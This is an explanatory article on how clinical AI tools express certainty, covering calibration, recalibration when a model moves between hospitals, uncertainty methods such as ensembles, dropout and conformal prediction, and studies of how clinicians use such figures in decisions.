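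More often, the psychologists trusted the model because it reached the same conclusion as they did. "I trust it more because I agree with it, or it agrees with me," one said, but added that both could be wrong. This kind of trust can be reasonable. If a clinician and a model are each right in 80% of yes-or-no cases and make their mistakes independently, they will agree in 68% of cases and be right in 94% of those. But the model at the Danish clinic had learned from the treatment choices of the clinic's own psychologists. It could have learned their mistakes too, which would make agreement much weaker evidence.

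Agreement also had a large effect on trust in a 2024 skin cancer experiment, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*. Clinicians' average trust score was 7.55 when they agreed with the AI's diagnosis and 4.80 when they disagreed. Adding explanations raised trust by about 17.5%. Clinicians in interviews ask for certainty figures, but trust in this experiment was almost identical for predictions that the system marked as high-certainty (6.95) and low-certainty (6.96).

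Explanations do not always increase trust. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI* (Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, 2024) reviewed ten studies published by March 2023. Trust rose in five and showed no clear change in three. In the other two, it could rise or fall depending on the explanation. Short, clear and clinically relevant explanations tended to increase trust, while complicated or contradictory ones could reduce it. The evidence was weak because all ten studies had at least a moderate risk of bias, and one had only two physicians.

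One of the ten studies found that physicians and pharmacists skipped explanations that slowed them down, or used explanations to confirm what they already thought. In a second study by the same team, 41 practitioners were more inclined to accept recommendations that came with explanations, but the explanations did not help them spot the wrong ones. This result resembles the one for Display A in the hundred-case example, where clinicians accepted more right results and more wrong ones.

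A newer review of medical imaging, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful* (2026), found more favourable results, with explanations increasing clinicians' trust or confidence in 24 of 33 assessments and having mixed effects in seven. But these results do not show that the extra trust was warranted. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that none of the ten studies they reviewed tried to determine the right level of trust.

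### Requests that neither display meets

Clinicians also ask for information that certainty figures and factor lists don't contain. The Danish psychologists wanted evidence that the model had worked on real patients, and a notice when they should not rely on it. The clinicians Tonekaboni and colleagues interviewed wanted to know where a model might fall short.

One response would be to show how often the tool had been right for similar patients, but it is hard to decide who counts as similar. Tonekaboni and colleagues note that two patients can reach the same outcome by very different routes. A narrow definition of similarity also leaves few cases, which makes the accuracy estimate less precise. If the tool was right for 18 of 20 similar patients, its observed accuracy is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 70% to 97%.

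All five psychologists objected that the model did not use what applicants had written in their own words. An applicant's scores can point clearly to depression while the text shows that the clinic's treatment would be unsuitable. The psychologists also wanted the tool to consider suicide risk and the severity of the illness. Explaining the questionnaire scores in more detail would not have supplied any of this information. One psychologist was willing to let the tool confirm that someone should go on to an interview, but not turn anyone away.

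Clinicians also commonly ask for help deciding what to do next. The clinicians in Toronto had little use for an explanation that would not affect their next step. For instance, knowing that age might be an important factor in a prediction does not help if patients of every age would get the same follow-up. *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* (Darla, Miltz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 57 clinicians at a health system in Atlanta, mostly from intensive care and emergency medicine. Of these, 45 agreed that understanding an AI's output increases their trust, but only 27 agreed that AI gives reliable insights.

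Darla and colleagues also showed 11 clinicians mock alerts that recommended a different intravenous fluid for certain patients with infections. Seven preferred a recommendation linked to supporting evidence, and ten preferred an alert that let them opt in to the change. The mock alerts differed in several ways, so it is hard to tell which feature the clinicians were responding to.

To recommend a treatment, the developer needs evidence of what happens to patients who receive it, which a risk model does not normally provide. A 30% risk of deterioration does not show whether the surgical patient would benefit from antibiotics, more fluid or another operation. A counterfactual, like a factor list, shows only what would change the model's output.

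## Where does a certainty figure come from, and when can it be believed?

The certainty figure that clinicians ask for starts as a raw score. A neural network that looks for one disease computes a single score, which can be any number, positive or negative. A standard formula, 1/(1 + e^−s) for a score s, converts it to a value between 0 and 1. A score of 0 becomes 50%, and a score of 0.85 becomes 70%. If the model chooses among several diagnoses, a similar formula turns the scores into percentages that add up to 100.

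The formula guarantees only that the result lies between 0 and 1, as a probability must. Developers have to compare the model's predictions with outcomes to find out whether it is calibrated, so that, for example, about 70% of the patients who get a figure of 70% have the disease.

A model can rank patients well and still be badly calibrated. Halving every risk from a good model would keep the patients in the same order, but all the figures would be wrong. Developers usually report ranking as the AUC, the chance that a random patient with the disease gets a higher score than a random patient without it (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) compares two models of ten-year cardiovascular risk tested on 2 million people in the UK. The AUCs were almost equal, at 0.771 for QRISK2-2011 and 0.776 for NICE Framingham, but NICE Framingham overestimated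 risk. At the traditional threshold of 20%, QRISK2 would have selected 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, and NICE Framingham 206.

### Reading a calibration plot

To draw a calibration plot, developers sort patients by predicted risk and divide them into groups, typically ten. They then plot each group's average predicted risk on the horizontal axis against the share of the group who had the outcome on the vertical axis, as *A simulation-based evaluation of machine learning models for clinical decision support* describes. The points of a well-calibrated model lie close to the diagonal. A point below the diagonal means the model overestimated that group's risk, for example by predicting an average of 70% when only half the patients had the disease.

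Often the points cross the diagonal because the high predicted risks are too high and the low ones too low. *Perioperative risk scores* gives the example of a model that predicts nearly 100% for patients of whom 75% have the outcome, and nearly 0% for patients of whom 25% do. The calibration slope measures this error. It is the factor by which to multiply the logarithm of the predicted odds to fit the outcomes, so its ideal value is 1. With a slope of 0.5 and no other error, a predicted risk of 90% (odds of 9) corresponds to an actual risk of 75% (odds of 3), and a predicted risk of 10% to an actual risk of 25%. A slope below 1 commonly results from overfitting, in which a model too flexible for the amount of data has learned its random noise. The calibration intercept shows whether predicted risks are too high or too low overall. Its ideal value is 0, and a negative value means that they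 are too high.

Many machine-learning papers instead report a single number, the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between predicted and observed frequency across the groups, weighted by group size. An error of 0.05 means the figures are off by about five percentage points on average.

A precise calibration plot requires many patients. Van Calster and colleagues cite a suggested minimum of 200 with the outcome and 200 without, so a hospital would need about 2,000 patients to check predictions of a disease that affects 10% of them. Even a perfect plot shows only that the figures are right on average within groups. Among patients with a figure of 30%, the true risk could be 40% for the older half and 20% for the younger half, and the point would still lie on the diagonal. Van Calster and colleagues call calibration for every possible combination of patient characteristics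 a utopian goal.

### Correcting the figures

Developers can often correct a badly calibrated model without retraining it. To recalibrate it, they compare its figures with the outcomes of patients who were not in its training data, then fit a curve that converts each figure to the observed rate. If 75% of the patients given a figure of 90% had the disease, the screen will show 75% instead of 90%. Platt scaling fits a smooth S-shaped curve, while isotonic regression fits a stepped curve that never goes down. Temperature scaling divides all the raw scores by one number. According to *Principled Uncertainty in Clinical AI* (2026), researchers proposed temperature scaling after finding that modern deep networks were systematically miscalibrated.

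Recalibration can greatly reduce calibration error. In *ARMD-Predict*, Nateghi Haredasht, Marshall and colleagues (2026) built models that estimate whether an antibiotic will work before the laboratory results are back. In 24 models from Stanford, recalibration cut the median calibration error from 0.32 to 0.014. The researchers warn that 0.014 is optimistic because they chose the best correction for each model on the same test data they used to report the error.

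An unsuitable curve can make calibration worse. When Eniolade (2026) applied Platt scaling to a model of chronic kidney disease, the model's calibration error rose from 0.031 to 0.307 (*Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction*).

These corrections also do not help a model distinguish higher-risk patients from lower-risk ones, because they leave how it ranks them essentially unchanged. A model that gave every patient on a ward the ward's average risk would be perfectly calibrated overall but useless for deciding whom to see first.

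### Moving a model to another hospital

Suppose a model is calibrated at a hospital where 30% of patients have a disease, and it gives one patient a 70% probability of having it. A second hospital, where only 10% of patients have the disease, installs the same model. If the disease presents the same way there, a patient with identical findings will also get 70%, but the correct figure is about 38%.

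The calculation is easiest in odds. At the first hospital, the odds of disease before anyone looks at the findings are 30 to 70, or 0.43. The findings raise the probability to 70%, which is odds of 70 to 30, or 2.33, so they multiply the odds by about 5.4. This factor is the likelihood ratio, which means the findings are about 5.4 times as common in people with the disease as in people without it. At the second hospital, the starting odds are 10 to 90, or 0.11. Multiplying by 5.4 gives odds of 0.60, which is a probability of 38%.

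Counting patients gives the same answer. Suppose that 49% of people with the disease have these findings, compared with 9% of people without it.

| Per 1,000 patients | First hospital | Second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Have the disease | 300 | 100 |
| Have the disease and these findings | 147 | 49 |
| Do not have the disease | 700 | 900 |
| Do not have the disease but have these findings | 63 | 81 |
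| Share with the disease among all who have these findings | 147 of 210 (70%) | 49 of 130 (38%) |

Unless someone corrects the software, the second hospital's screens will show 70% for all 130 patients, 81 of whom do not have the disease. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) documented such problems across 30 medical image tasks and recommended estimating how common the disease is locally and recalibrating before use.

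Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues built the correction into a research website, where users can enter their own hospital's rate of antibiotic resistance. The formula is the calculation above in logarithms:

logit(local figure) = logit(model's figure) − logit(rate in training data) + logit(local rate)

Here logit means the natural logarithm of the odds. To test the correction, the researchers trained models on three of four US medical centres and applied them to the fourth. The correction reduced calibration error in 15 of 20 comparisons, and the average error fell from 0.044 to 0.033. In the five comparisons where resistance rates differed by at least three percentage points, the average fell from 0.061 to 0.037. The gain was larger when the researchers resampled the data to create a resistance rate of 40%. The median error then fell from 0.20 to 0.06. However, they used the fourth centre's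 true resistance rate, which a real hospital would have to estimate from past records.

The correction also assumes that the disease presents in the same way. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model of blocked coronary arteries, developed at 18 centres where 31% of patients had the condition and then tested in Innsbruck, where 44% did. The correction would have raised every patient's figure, but the figures were already too high (an intercept of −1.04) and too extreme (a slope of 0.63), so raising them would have worsened calibration. Re-estimating the model's weights on the Innsbruck patients improved it.

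### How well calibration survives the move

Hospitals differ in much more than how common a disease is. They receive patients by different routes, measure things with different equipment and treat people differently. Tests at new sites have often found large losses of calibration:

- *Development and external validation of an interpretable machine learning model* predicted long stays in intensive care after heart bypass surgery. The calibration slope was 0.973 in held-out patients from the original database and 0.634 in 5,972 patients from another. The AUC also fell, from 0.774 to 0.645.
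- *MRI-derived deep-feature model for differentiating stage I endometrial carcinoma* tested several models that distinguish early cancer of the womb lining from a precancerous condition. Their slopes were close to 1 in training, 0.67 to 0.91 in internal tests and 0.13 to 0.84 at a second centre.
- *Comparative screening performance and multicenter validation of novel inflammatory biomarkers* applied a model of diabetic foot ulcers to an outside hospital without recalibration and found a slope of −0.03. The predicted risks there had essentially no relation to who had an ulcer. A closely related version had a slope of 1.000 on the patients used to develop it.

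When a model is used at a new hospital, its ranking of patients can worsen less than its calibration. In *Enhancing decision-making in glioblastoma surgery through an explainable human-AI collaboration*, a model that predicted how much of a brain tumour surgeons could remove had an AUC of 0.78 in 174 outside patients, about as good as before. But its predictions of complete removal were overconfident, and the researchers concluded that new hospitals would need to recalibrate it.

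One successful outside test is also limited evidence, because a model may pass at a hospital that resembles the original and fail at the next. *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts* (2026) compared six groups of surgical patients and found that calibration worsened as the new patients and their outcomes differed more from those in the development data. An earlier analysis of COVID-19 models in low- and middle-income countries, *Validation of prognostic models predicting mortality or ICU admission*, found average calibration slopes between 0.37 and 0.85. Even for the best of the four models, the slope expected in a new country ranged from 0.45 to 1.25.

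### Two kinds of doubt

A model can give two patients the same calibrated 30% risk of deterioration for different reasons. It may have learned from thousands of patients like the first, 30% of whom deteriorated. It may have had almost no patients like the second to learn from, so their 30% is a rough estimate that could have been 5% or 60%.

The doubt about the first patient is inherent in the case, and researchers call it aleatoric. The doubt about the second comes from a lack of knowledge and is called epistemic. According to *Machine Learning* (2025), machine-learning researchers usually use "epistemic" for the uncertainty that remains about the model's internal numbers after training, which more training data would reduce.

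Which uncertainty counts as inherent depends on the information the model receives. Wang, Duell and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI*, describe a lung cancer model that wrongly gave a positive result for a 71-year-old man. The model's input recorded only whether he smoked, and an oncologist remarked that one would have to know how much. More records of the same kind would not settle that doubt, but asking how many cigarettes he smoked per day might. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that researchers use the two terms in contradictory ways and should replace the distinction.

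The distinction is still useful in practice because the two kinds of uncertainty call for different responses. *Principled Uncertainty in Clinical AI* suggests that high aleatoric uncertainty may point to noisy measurements, which a clinician could repeat. High epistemic uncertainty suggests an unfamiliar kind of patient, whose case should go to an expert.

### Ensembles and random dropout

A single network gives both patients the same 30%. One way to tell them apart is to train an ensemble, a set of networks that differ in their random starting values, and compare the answers. Suppose five networks give the first patient 28%, 29%, 30%, 31% and 32%, and the second 5%, 20%, 20%, 45% and 60%. Both averages are 30%, but the wide spread for the second patient shows that the training data did not determine the answer.

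Training several large networks takes a lot of computation, but Monte Carlo dropout gets a similar spread of answers from one. During training, many networks already use dropout, which switches off a random selection of their internal units at each step so that the network does not depend too heavily on any of them. Developers can leave dropout on after training and run the same patient's data through the network repeatedly, with different units switched off each time. *Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty and Entropy-Thresholded Selective Prediction* (2026) did this 20 times for each brain scan and averaged the answers. The researchers turned to dropout after a method that takes less computation, a confidence signal trained along with the diagnosis, had failed outright.

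They then measured uncertainty by the entropy of the average, which is highest when the probability is spread evenly over the possible diagnoses. This figure combines the two kinds of doubt. In a choice between two diagnoses, 20 answers of 50% give the same average, and so the same entropy, as 10 answers of 0% and 10 of 100%. Only the spread of the separate answers shows whether a case is hard for everyone or the network is unstable on it.

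Both methods have had some success on medical images. In *Bayesian uncertainty estimation improves clinical decision making in medical AI agents* (2026), the spread from dropout identified chest X-ray predictions that looked confident but were unreliable. *Uncertainty Identifies Difficult Samples Across Methods* (2026) compared the methods on skin images from many institutions. On two classification tasks, ensembles had lower calibration errors (0.013 and 0.019) than dropout (0.043 and 0.059). The images from one Australian hospital were unusually difficult, and the ensemble was right on 72% of them, compared with 63% for the next-best method.

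Networks trained on the same data can share the same mistake, so agreement among their answers is only limited evidence that they are right. *Position* (2025) argues that existing estimates of epistemic uncertainty are incomplete for this reason. If a whole class of models is too simple to fit the truth, the models can still agree closely, and the standard calculation attributes the remaining error to noise in the data.

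*SECURE-AI* (2026) found an extreme case in a model that detects coughs in sound recordings. With 20 dropout passes, average uncertainty was lower for wrong answers (0.451) than for right ones (0.571). On one dataset, keeping only the least uncertain half of the predictions lowered accuracy by 17.8 percentage points, when it should have raised it. The model made the same mistakes on every pass, so the method had no disagreement to detect.

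### Why models are confidently wrong on unfamiliar patients

Training adjusts a model until its answers fit the patients in the data, but does little to control its answers for patients who are very different. In a simple model where the raw score rises steadily with a blood value, a patient with twice the highest value in the training data gets an even higher score, which is converted to a certainty figure close to 100% although no patient in the data supports it. Models made of decision trees fail differently because they treat any value beyond the training range like the most extreme values within it, so neither the prediction nor the interval around it changes as the value moves further outside that range.

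Another problem arises when the true diagnosis is not on the model's list. The percentages must still add up to 100, so a network trained to recognize four eye conditions will divide all its probability among those four even if the patient has a fifth.

Wang and colleagues tested whether uncertainty methods detect such cases. They trained networks on retinal scans showing three diseases or a normal eye, then added scans of other diseases to the test. They measured how often an unfamiliar scan got a higher uncertainty figure than a familiar one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Ensembles scored 0.497 and dropout 0.392, so dropout usually gave the unfamiliar diseases lower uncertainty. Both did much better when the unfamiliar scans were chest X-rays (0.900 and 0.844), but a hospital is far more likely to see an eye disease the model wasn't trained on than to put a chest X-ray into an eye model.

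The results were better for blood cells, where ensembles scored 0.943 and dropout 0.880 on unfamiliar types of bone marrow cell. Wang and colleagues' method, which measures how badly a network reconstructs its input, scored 0.977 on the unfamiliar eye diseases and 0.946 on the bone marrow cells. They designed both the method and the comparison, so the method needs independent testing.

An error in the data can also make a patient look unfamiliar to the model, or misleadingly familiar. İlgen, Tolias and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Integration of AI in Cancer Genomics*, point out that a missing file usually stops the software, whereas a wrong unit or a valid but incorrect code goes unnoticed. For example, a normal blood creatinine is about 1 in the units common in the United States and about 88 in those common in Europe. A model that expects US units but receives the European figure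 could report severe kidney failure with great certainty.

### Lists that contain the right answer at a chosen rate

Conformal prediction replaces the single percentage with a list of possible answers. Suppose a hospital wants the list to contain the true diagnosis for 90% of patients. It has records of 99 past patients with known diagnoses, and none of these records were used to train the model.

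1. Score each past patient as one minus the probability that the model gave to the true diagnosis. If it gave the true diagnosis 80%, the score is 0.2. If it gave it only 10%, the score is 0.9.
2. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest. Suppose it is 0.85.
3. For a new patient, list every diagnosis with a score of 0.85 or less, which means every diagnosis to which the model gives at least 15%.

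If the model gives a breathless patient 55% for pneumonia, 30% for heart failure, 10% for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) and 5% for anything else, the screen lists pneumonia and heart failure.

The 90th score is the right cutoff because the new patient brings the total to 100. If this patient comes from the same population as the other 99, their score is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the true diagnosis is on the list. This holds even if the model's percentages are not calibrated. In the example, the model's percentages for the two listed diagnoses add up to 85%, while the 90% is how often the list would include the true diagnosis over many patients.

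A list can meet its target and still be of little use. Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, consider a test with two possible answers, where 90% of lists should include the correct one. The software could give only the correct answer for 80% of patients, only the wrong answer for 10%, and both answers for the other 10%. It could also give both answers for 90% of patients and only the wrong answer for the other 10%. Both cases meet the target, but in the second, every patient who gets only one answer gets the wrong one.

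The average can also hide a group for whom the method usually fails. You, Ou and colleagues (2026) predicted deaths among intensive care patients from 82 US hospitals in *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift*. With one of their models, the lists contained the true outcome for 89.5% of patients overall, but included death for only 16.1% of the patients who died. The overall figure could still be high because fewer than 11% of patients died. For example, if 100 of 1,000 patients die, and the lists are right for 16 of them and for 879 of the 900 survivors, the lists are right for 895 patients, or 89.5%.

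In a study by You and colleagues, calibrating separately by predicted risk and outcome raised the rate among patients who died to 90.8%. But 63.7% of all patients then got a list containing both survival and death, which gives a clinician no information. Mehrtens and colleagues found a similar imbalance in skin images, where the lists contained the true answer too often for ordinary moles and too rarely for melanoma.

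The guarantee also depends on new patients resembling the ones used for calibration. Eniolade built five kidney disease models from the records of 400 patients in Vellore, India, and tested them on 97 patients in Boston. The lists were meant to contain the correct answer for 90% of patients. They did so for 80% to 98% of the Indian test patients but only 21% to 25% of the Boston patients. The test was deliberately harsh. Seven of the 24 inputs were missing in Boston, so Eniolade filled them in with typical values from the Indian data, and the models then ranked patients no better than chance, or only slightly better. One model's failure was visible, because its list was empty for more than half of the Boston patients. But another model gave every Boston patient exactly one answer, which was wrong for about three in four.

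Mehrtens and colleagues ran a less extreme test with tissue slides. They trained networks on images from three clinics, and the lists fell short of their target at two others. Recalibrating with 1,000 images from the new clinics brought the lists back to their target, but experts had to label those images first.

The method can still work when it is transferred to new groups of patients. *A Multi-Cohort Validation of Censoring-Aware Conformal Lower Predictive Bounds* (2026) used a related technique to predict a minimum survival time for each cancer patient. When the researchers applied the bounds to three other groups of patients without recalibration, the estimated share who lived at least that long stayed between 0.96 and 1.01 (the estimate can exceed 1 because it adjusts for patients whose follow-up ended early). But one group had only ten deaths or other recorded events, and the typical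 bound in another was just 54 days, which is easy to meet.

Software can sometimes detect that a case is unlike its training data. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) compared 12 methods on seven engineering datasets. When the test data went far beyond the training data, intervals from the methods that always gave an answer contained the true value only 40% to 75% of the time. A version of conformal prediction that weights past cases by how closely they match the new data gave no answer for 98% of cases outside the training range.

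Even that version cannot detect a change that leaves the inputs unchanged. If a new treatment halves the death rate, patients with the same readings as last year's patients have a lower risk, and the hospital will learn this only by following up its own patients.

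## Does showing certainty improve clinicians' decisions?

A certainty figure benefits patients only if clinicians make better decisions when they see it. *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists' Reaction Time and Decision-Making* (Lester, Rowell and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 30 pharmacists in the United States. The pharmacists did a routine task, checking that the pills in a filled vial matched the prescription. For each check, they compared a photograph of the vial's contents with a reference photograph of the right drug, then accepted or rejected the vial. Each pharmacist did 100 checks with AI and 100 without.

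The researchers randomly assigned each pharmacist to one of two AI displays. Fifteen pharmacists saw four tick boxes showing whether the pills' imprint, colour, shape and score line matched the prescription. The other fifteen saw the tick boxes and a histogram of the network's probabilities, one from each of 50 runs with random dropout. A tall green peak meant the runs gave similar results, while a flat, multicoloured spread meant the results varied.

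The model normally identifies 98.46% of pills correctly, but the researchers added enough errors to lower this to 79%. Its advice was right slightly more often, in 82 of the 100 checks, because it correctly advised rejecting three misfilled vials even though it misidentified the pills in them. The table shows how often the pharmacists made the right decision.

| | Checks per person | No AI | Tick boxes | Tick boxes and histogram |
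|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misfilled vial, AI rightly advises rejecting it | 22 | 81.2% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| Misfilled vial, AI wrongly advises accepting it | 2 | 81.2% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| Correct vial, AI rightly advises accepting it | 60 | 94.6% | 99.2% | 94.1% |
| Correct vial, AI wrongly advises rejecting it | 16 | 94.6% | 81.2% | 86.2% |
| All checks | 100 | 91.3% | 94.2% | 93.1% |

(The checks without AI used different photographs, and the study gives one no-AI rate for all misfilled vials and one for all correct vials.)

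Lester and colleagues conclude that the histogram protected pharmacists against bad advice to approve a misfilled vial. Pharmacists who saw it made the right decision 83.3% of the time, compared with 76.7% for those who saw only tick boxes. But each group had just 15 pharmacists making two such checks each, so the difference is between 25 and 23 right decisions out of 30. Even if the 30 decisions in each group are treated as independent, the data are compatible with anything from a loss of about 14 percentage points to a gain of about 27. Everyone also saw the same two vials, so the result may depend on those photographs. The study therefore cannot show whether the histogram protects against this error, which is the most dangerous one because the patient gets the wrong drug.

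The other results involve many more decisions. The histogram group followed wrong advice in 14% of cases, compared with 19% for the tick-box group (about 38 and 52 of 270 cases, calculated from the percentages). But the histogram group also followed right advice less often, in 95% of cases compared with 97%. Because the AI was usually right, the histogram group made slightly fewer correct decisions overall.

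Total accuracy counts all mistakes equally, although rejecting a correctly filled vial usually leads only to a second check. Suppose a pharmacy fills 1,000 vials, 20 of them wrongly, and the AI's advice is always right. If pharmacists behaved as they did in the study, those with the histogram would catch about 19 of the 20 misfilled vials and reject 58 good ones. Those with tick boxes alone would catch about 18 and reject 8 good ones. A pharmacy might reasonably accept 50 extra checks to catch one more wrong drug. However, pharmacists may behave differently when misfilled vials are much rarer than in the study, where they made up 24% of the total.

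Lester and colleagues suggest that the histogram made pharmacists doubt the advice and therefore act more cautiously. The histogram group may also have been more cautious to begin with. Each group had only 15 people, the histogram group was about seven years younger, and Lester and colleagues don't report each group's results without AI.

A separate analysis of the same experiment found that the histogram significantly increased pharmacists' trust in the AI. Yet the group that saw the histogram followed the AI's advice less often overall (80% of checks, compared with 83%).

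### Does the extra information take more effort?

The researchers also tracked the pharmacists' eyes through their webcams. *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists* (Tsai, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports that the histogram group looked at the photograph of the filled vial for a median of 0.92 seconds per check, compared with 0.80 seconds for the group that saw only tick boxes. The histogram group looked last at the histogram in 51% of checks and at the vial in 24%, while the tick-box group looked last at the vial in 48%.

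Tsai and colleagues interpret the longer looks as extra mental effort, possibly because the histogram confused people or made them second-guess the advice. They favour the simpler tick boxes for a task like this, whereas Lester and colleagues, who studied the same 30 pharmacists, favour the histogram. The histogram group decided faster on average in all four situations, by 0.3 to 1.9 seconds. Their longer looks at the pills may be the careful checking that a certainty display is supposed to encourage, but eye movements cannot distinguish this from confusion.

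### The clinician has to do better where the model is unsure

In theory, people should follow a model when it is confident and rely more on their own judgement when it isn't. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, tested this with 72 online workers, who used census data to guess whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. The model was right about 84% of the time, and its confidence figures closely matched how often it was right. Half the participants saw how many times out of 10 the model was right for similar people.

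As intended, participants trusted the model more when its confidence was higher, even when they had to decide whether to hand over a case without seeing the model's answer. But the confidence figure did not make their final decisions more accurate. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the participants may not have known enough to make up for the model's errors. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) make the same point in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, writing that people also struggled with the cases in which the model had low confidence.

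The hypothetical tool from earlier shows why this matters. It is right in 90 of 100 cases, including 14 of the 20 in which it gives only 70% certainty. Suppose a clinician decides those 20 herself and follows the tool in the other 80. If she gets 14 of the 20 right, the total is still 90, exactly what she would have achieved by always following the tool. If she gets 17 right, the total rises to 93, and if she gets 11 right, it falls to 87. The change in correct decisions is

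number of uncertain cases × (clinician's accuracy on them − model's accuracy on them)

Her accuracy on the other 80 cases makes no difference. A blurred X-ray may be hard for both her and the model, and then even a perfectly calibrated warning does not give her a better answer. She is more likely to improve on the model if she can examine the patient or order another test.

Zhang and colleagues gave some participants information that they withheld from the model, marital status, and told them the model lacked it. This probably gave those participants little advantage, because the model's accuracy fell only from 84% to 83% without it.

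A later experiment found a small benefit. Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues (2023), in *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making*, asked 445 lay people to predict incomes, credit risks or students' results. Participants who saw the AI's uncertainty were slightly more accurate than those who saw only its prediction, though the statistical evidence was weak (p = 0.049, just under the usual limit of 0.05). Their confidence also matched their accuracy better. Only 7 of the 148 people who saw the uncertainty were more accurate than the AI, compared with 2 of the 150 who saw only the prediction. The participants had little to add because they and the AI had the same information about each case.

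The researchers had also checked the uncertainty estimates against the true answers before showing them to anyone. A hospital can do this for past patients but not for the patient in front of the clinician.

### Radiologists who received probabilities

Clinicians often have information that a model lacks. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, studied professional radiologists who received AI predictions as probabilities. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026) reanalyses part of the experiment, in which 159 radiologists each read 60 X-ray cases. They read 15 cases under each of four conditions, with or without the AI's probabilities and with or without the patient's clinical history.

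On average, the clinical history improved the radiologists' performance, but the AI's probabilities did not. Agarwal and colleagues report the same result in a revised version from August 2026. They attribute the lack of improvement from the AI's probabilities to two mistakes by the radiologists, who gave the AI's predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of what they had seen themselves.

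To illustrate the second mistake, suppose that 20% of patients like this one have pneumonia, which is odds of 1 to 4. The radiologist sees a shadow that is four times as common in people with pneumonia as in those without it, which raises the odds to 1 to 1, or 50%. The AI also gives 50%. If the AI found separate evidence of equal strength, the odds rise again to 4 to 1, or 80%. If it responded to the same shadow, the probability stays at 50%. A radiologist who treats the two readings as independent will arrive at 80% in both cases. In practice, the evidence usually overlaps in part, so the correct probability is somewhere between 50% and 80%, and the radiologist can't tell where from the AI's 50%.

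Giving the AI too little weight matters most when it disagrees with the radiologist. According to *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), many of the radiologists overrode confident predictions with less accurate judgements of their own, even though they had been told that the scores were well calibrated. The paper suggests that using probabilities takes mental effort, so people may ignore them or fall back on rough rules when they are short of time. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) found a similar tendency, which it calls automation neglect, in an experiment where the AI gave advice in words instead of numbers. Automation neglect is roughly the opposite of automation bias, and a certainty figure that makes clinicians more doubtful could make it worse.

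If people give accurate certainty figures too little weight, exaggerated figures might lead to better decisions. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) describes an earlier study in which presenting a model as more confident than it was could improve people's accuracy. This would be risky in a hospital, because clinicians who learned that the figures were inflated would have good reason to discount them further.

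Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can overcome these mistakes, it is usually better to give a case to either a radiologist or the AI alone than to a radiologist with AI help. But their experiment compared AI probabilities with no AI, so it cannot show whether radiologists would have done better or worse with a plain yes-or-no answer from the same AI.

### When the warning is on the wrong case

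A certainty figure can also fail because a model can give a wrong answer with high certainty. Wang and colleagues showed five medical experts nine images of blood cells, each with the model's answer and an uncertainty score. The model was wrong on six images, three with a high uncertainty score and three with a low one. The experts agreed with the wrong answers in 12 of 30 responses (40%). Wang and colleagues conclude that uncertainty scores alone are not enough to prevent over-reliance.

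That conclusion may be correct, but Wang and colleagues do not report how many of the 12 responses were about answers with low uncertainty scores. If all of them were, the experts heeded every warning they received, and the problem was that the score missed half of the errors. If many were about answers with high scores, the experts ignored correct warnings. The study also had no comparison group without scores, so the experts might have agreed with even more wrong answers if they had seen only the model's predictions.

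Poelitz and colleagues' study of 210 people separates these two problems better, though the task was a puzzle. Participants judged whether an AI had chosen the piece that another person had described to it, without seeing the piece themselves. When they read only the AI's ordinary messages, they accepted 78% of its wrong choices and could not distinguish them from right ones. The researchers then added a precise description of the chosen piece and, when they knew the choice was wrong, an expression of doubt. Participants then accepted 36% of the wrong choices and still accepted 74% of the right ones.

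The researchers also used the model's own uncertainty to decide where to add the doubt, but this uncertainty was only slightly better than chance at identifying errors (about 0.55, where 0.5 is guessing). Participants took these warnings seriously too, but did not make better decisions. People can use a warning that reliably appears on wrong answers, so a developer of a clinical tool would need to show that its uncertainty figure identifies errors well before expecting a similar benefit.

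### Percentages, frequencies, ranges and lists

A display can show a certainty of 70% as a percentage or as "7 out of 10 similar cases". Zhang and colleagues used the second format because earlier research suggested that people understand frequencies better than probabilities, but they did not compare the two formats.

*Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024) compared ways of showing uncertainty in skin cancer screening. According to Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, showing it as frequencies helped users rely on the AI more appropriately and reduced confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. Users' age and familiarity with statistics also affected the results. Participants had to learn five warning signs of skin cancer before they started. Dermatologists already know these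 signs and may have much firmer first opinions, so the advantage of frequencies might be different for them.

The choice of graphic may matter less. In a second experiment with 600 lay people, Marusich and colleagues compared a needle on a scale with a dot plot, and a single value with a whole distribution. They found no meaningful difference in accuracy between these versions.

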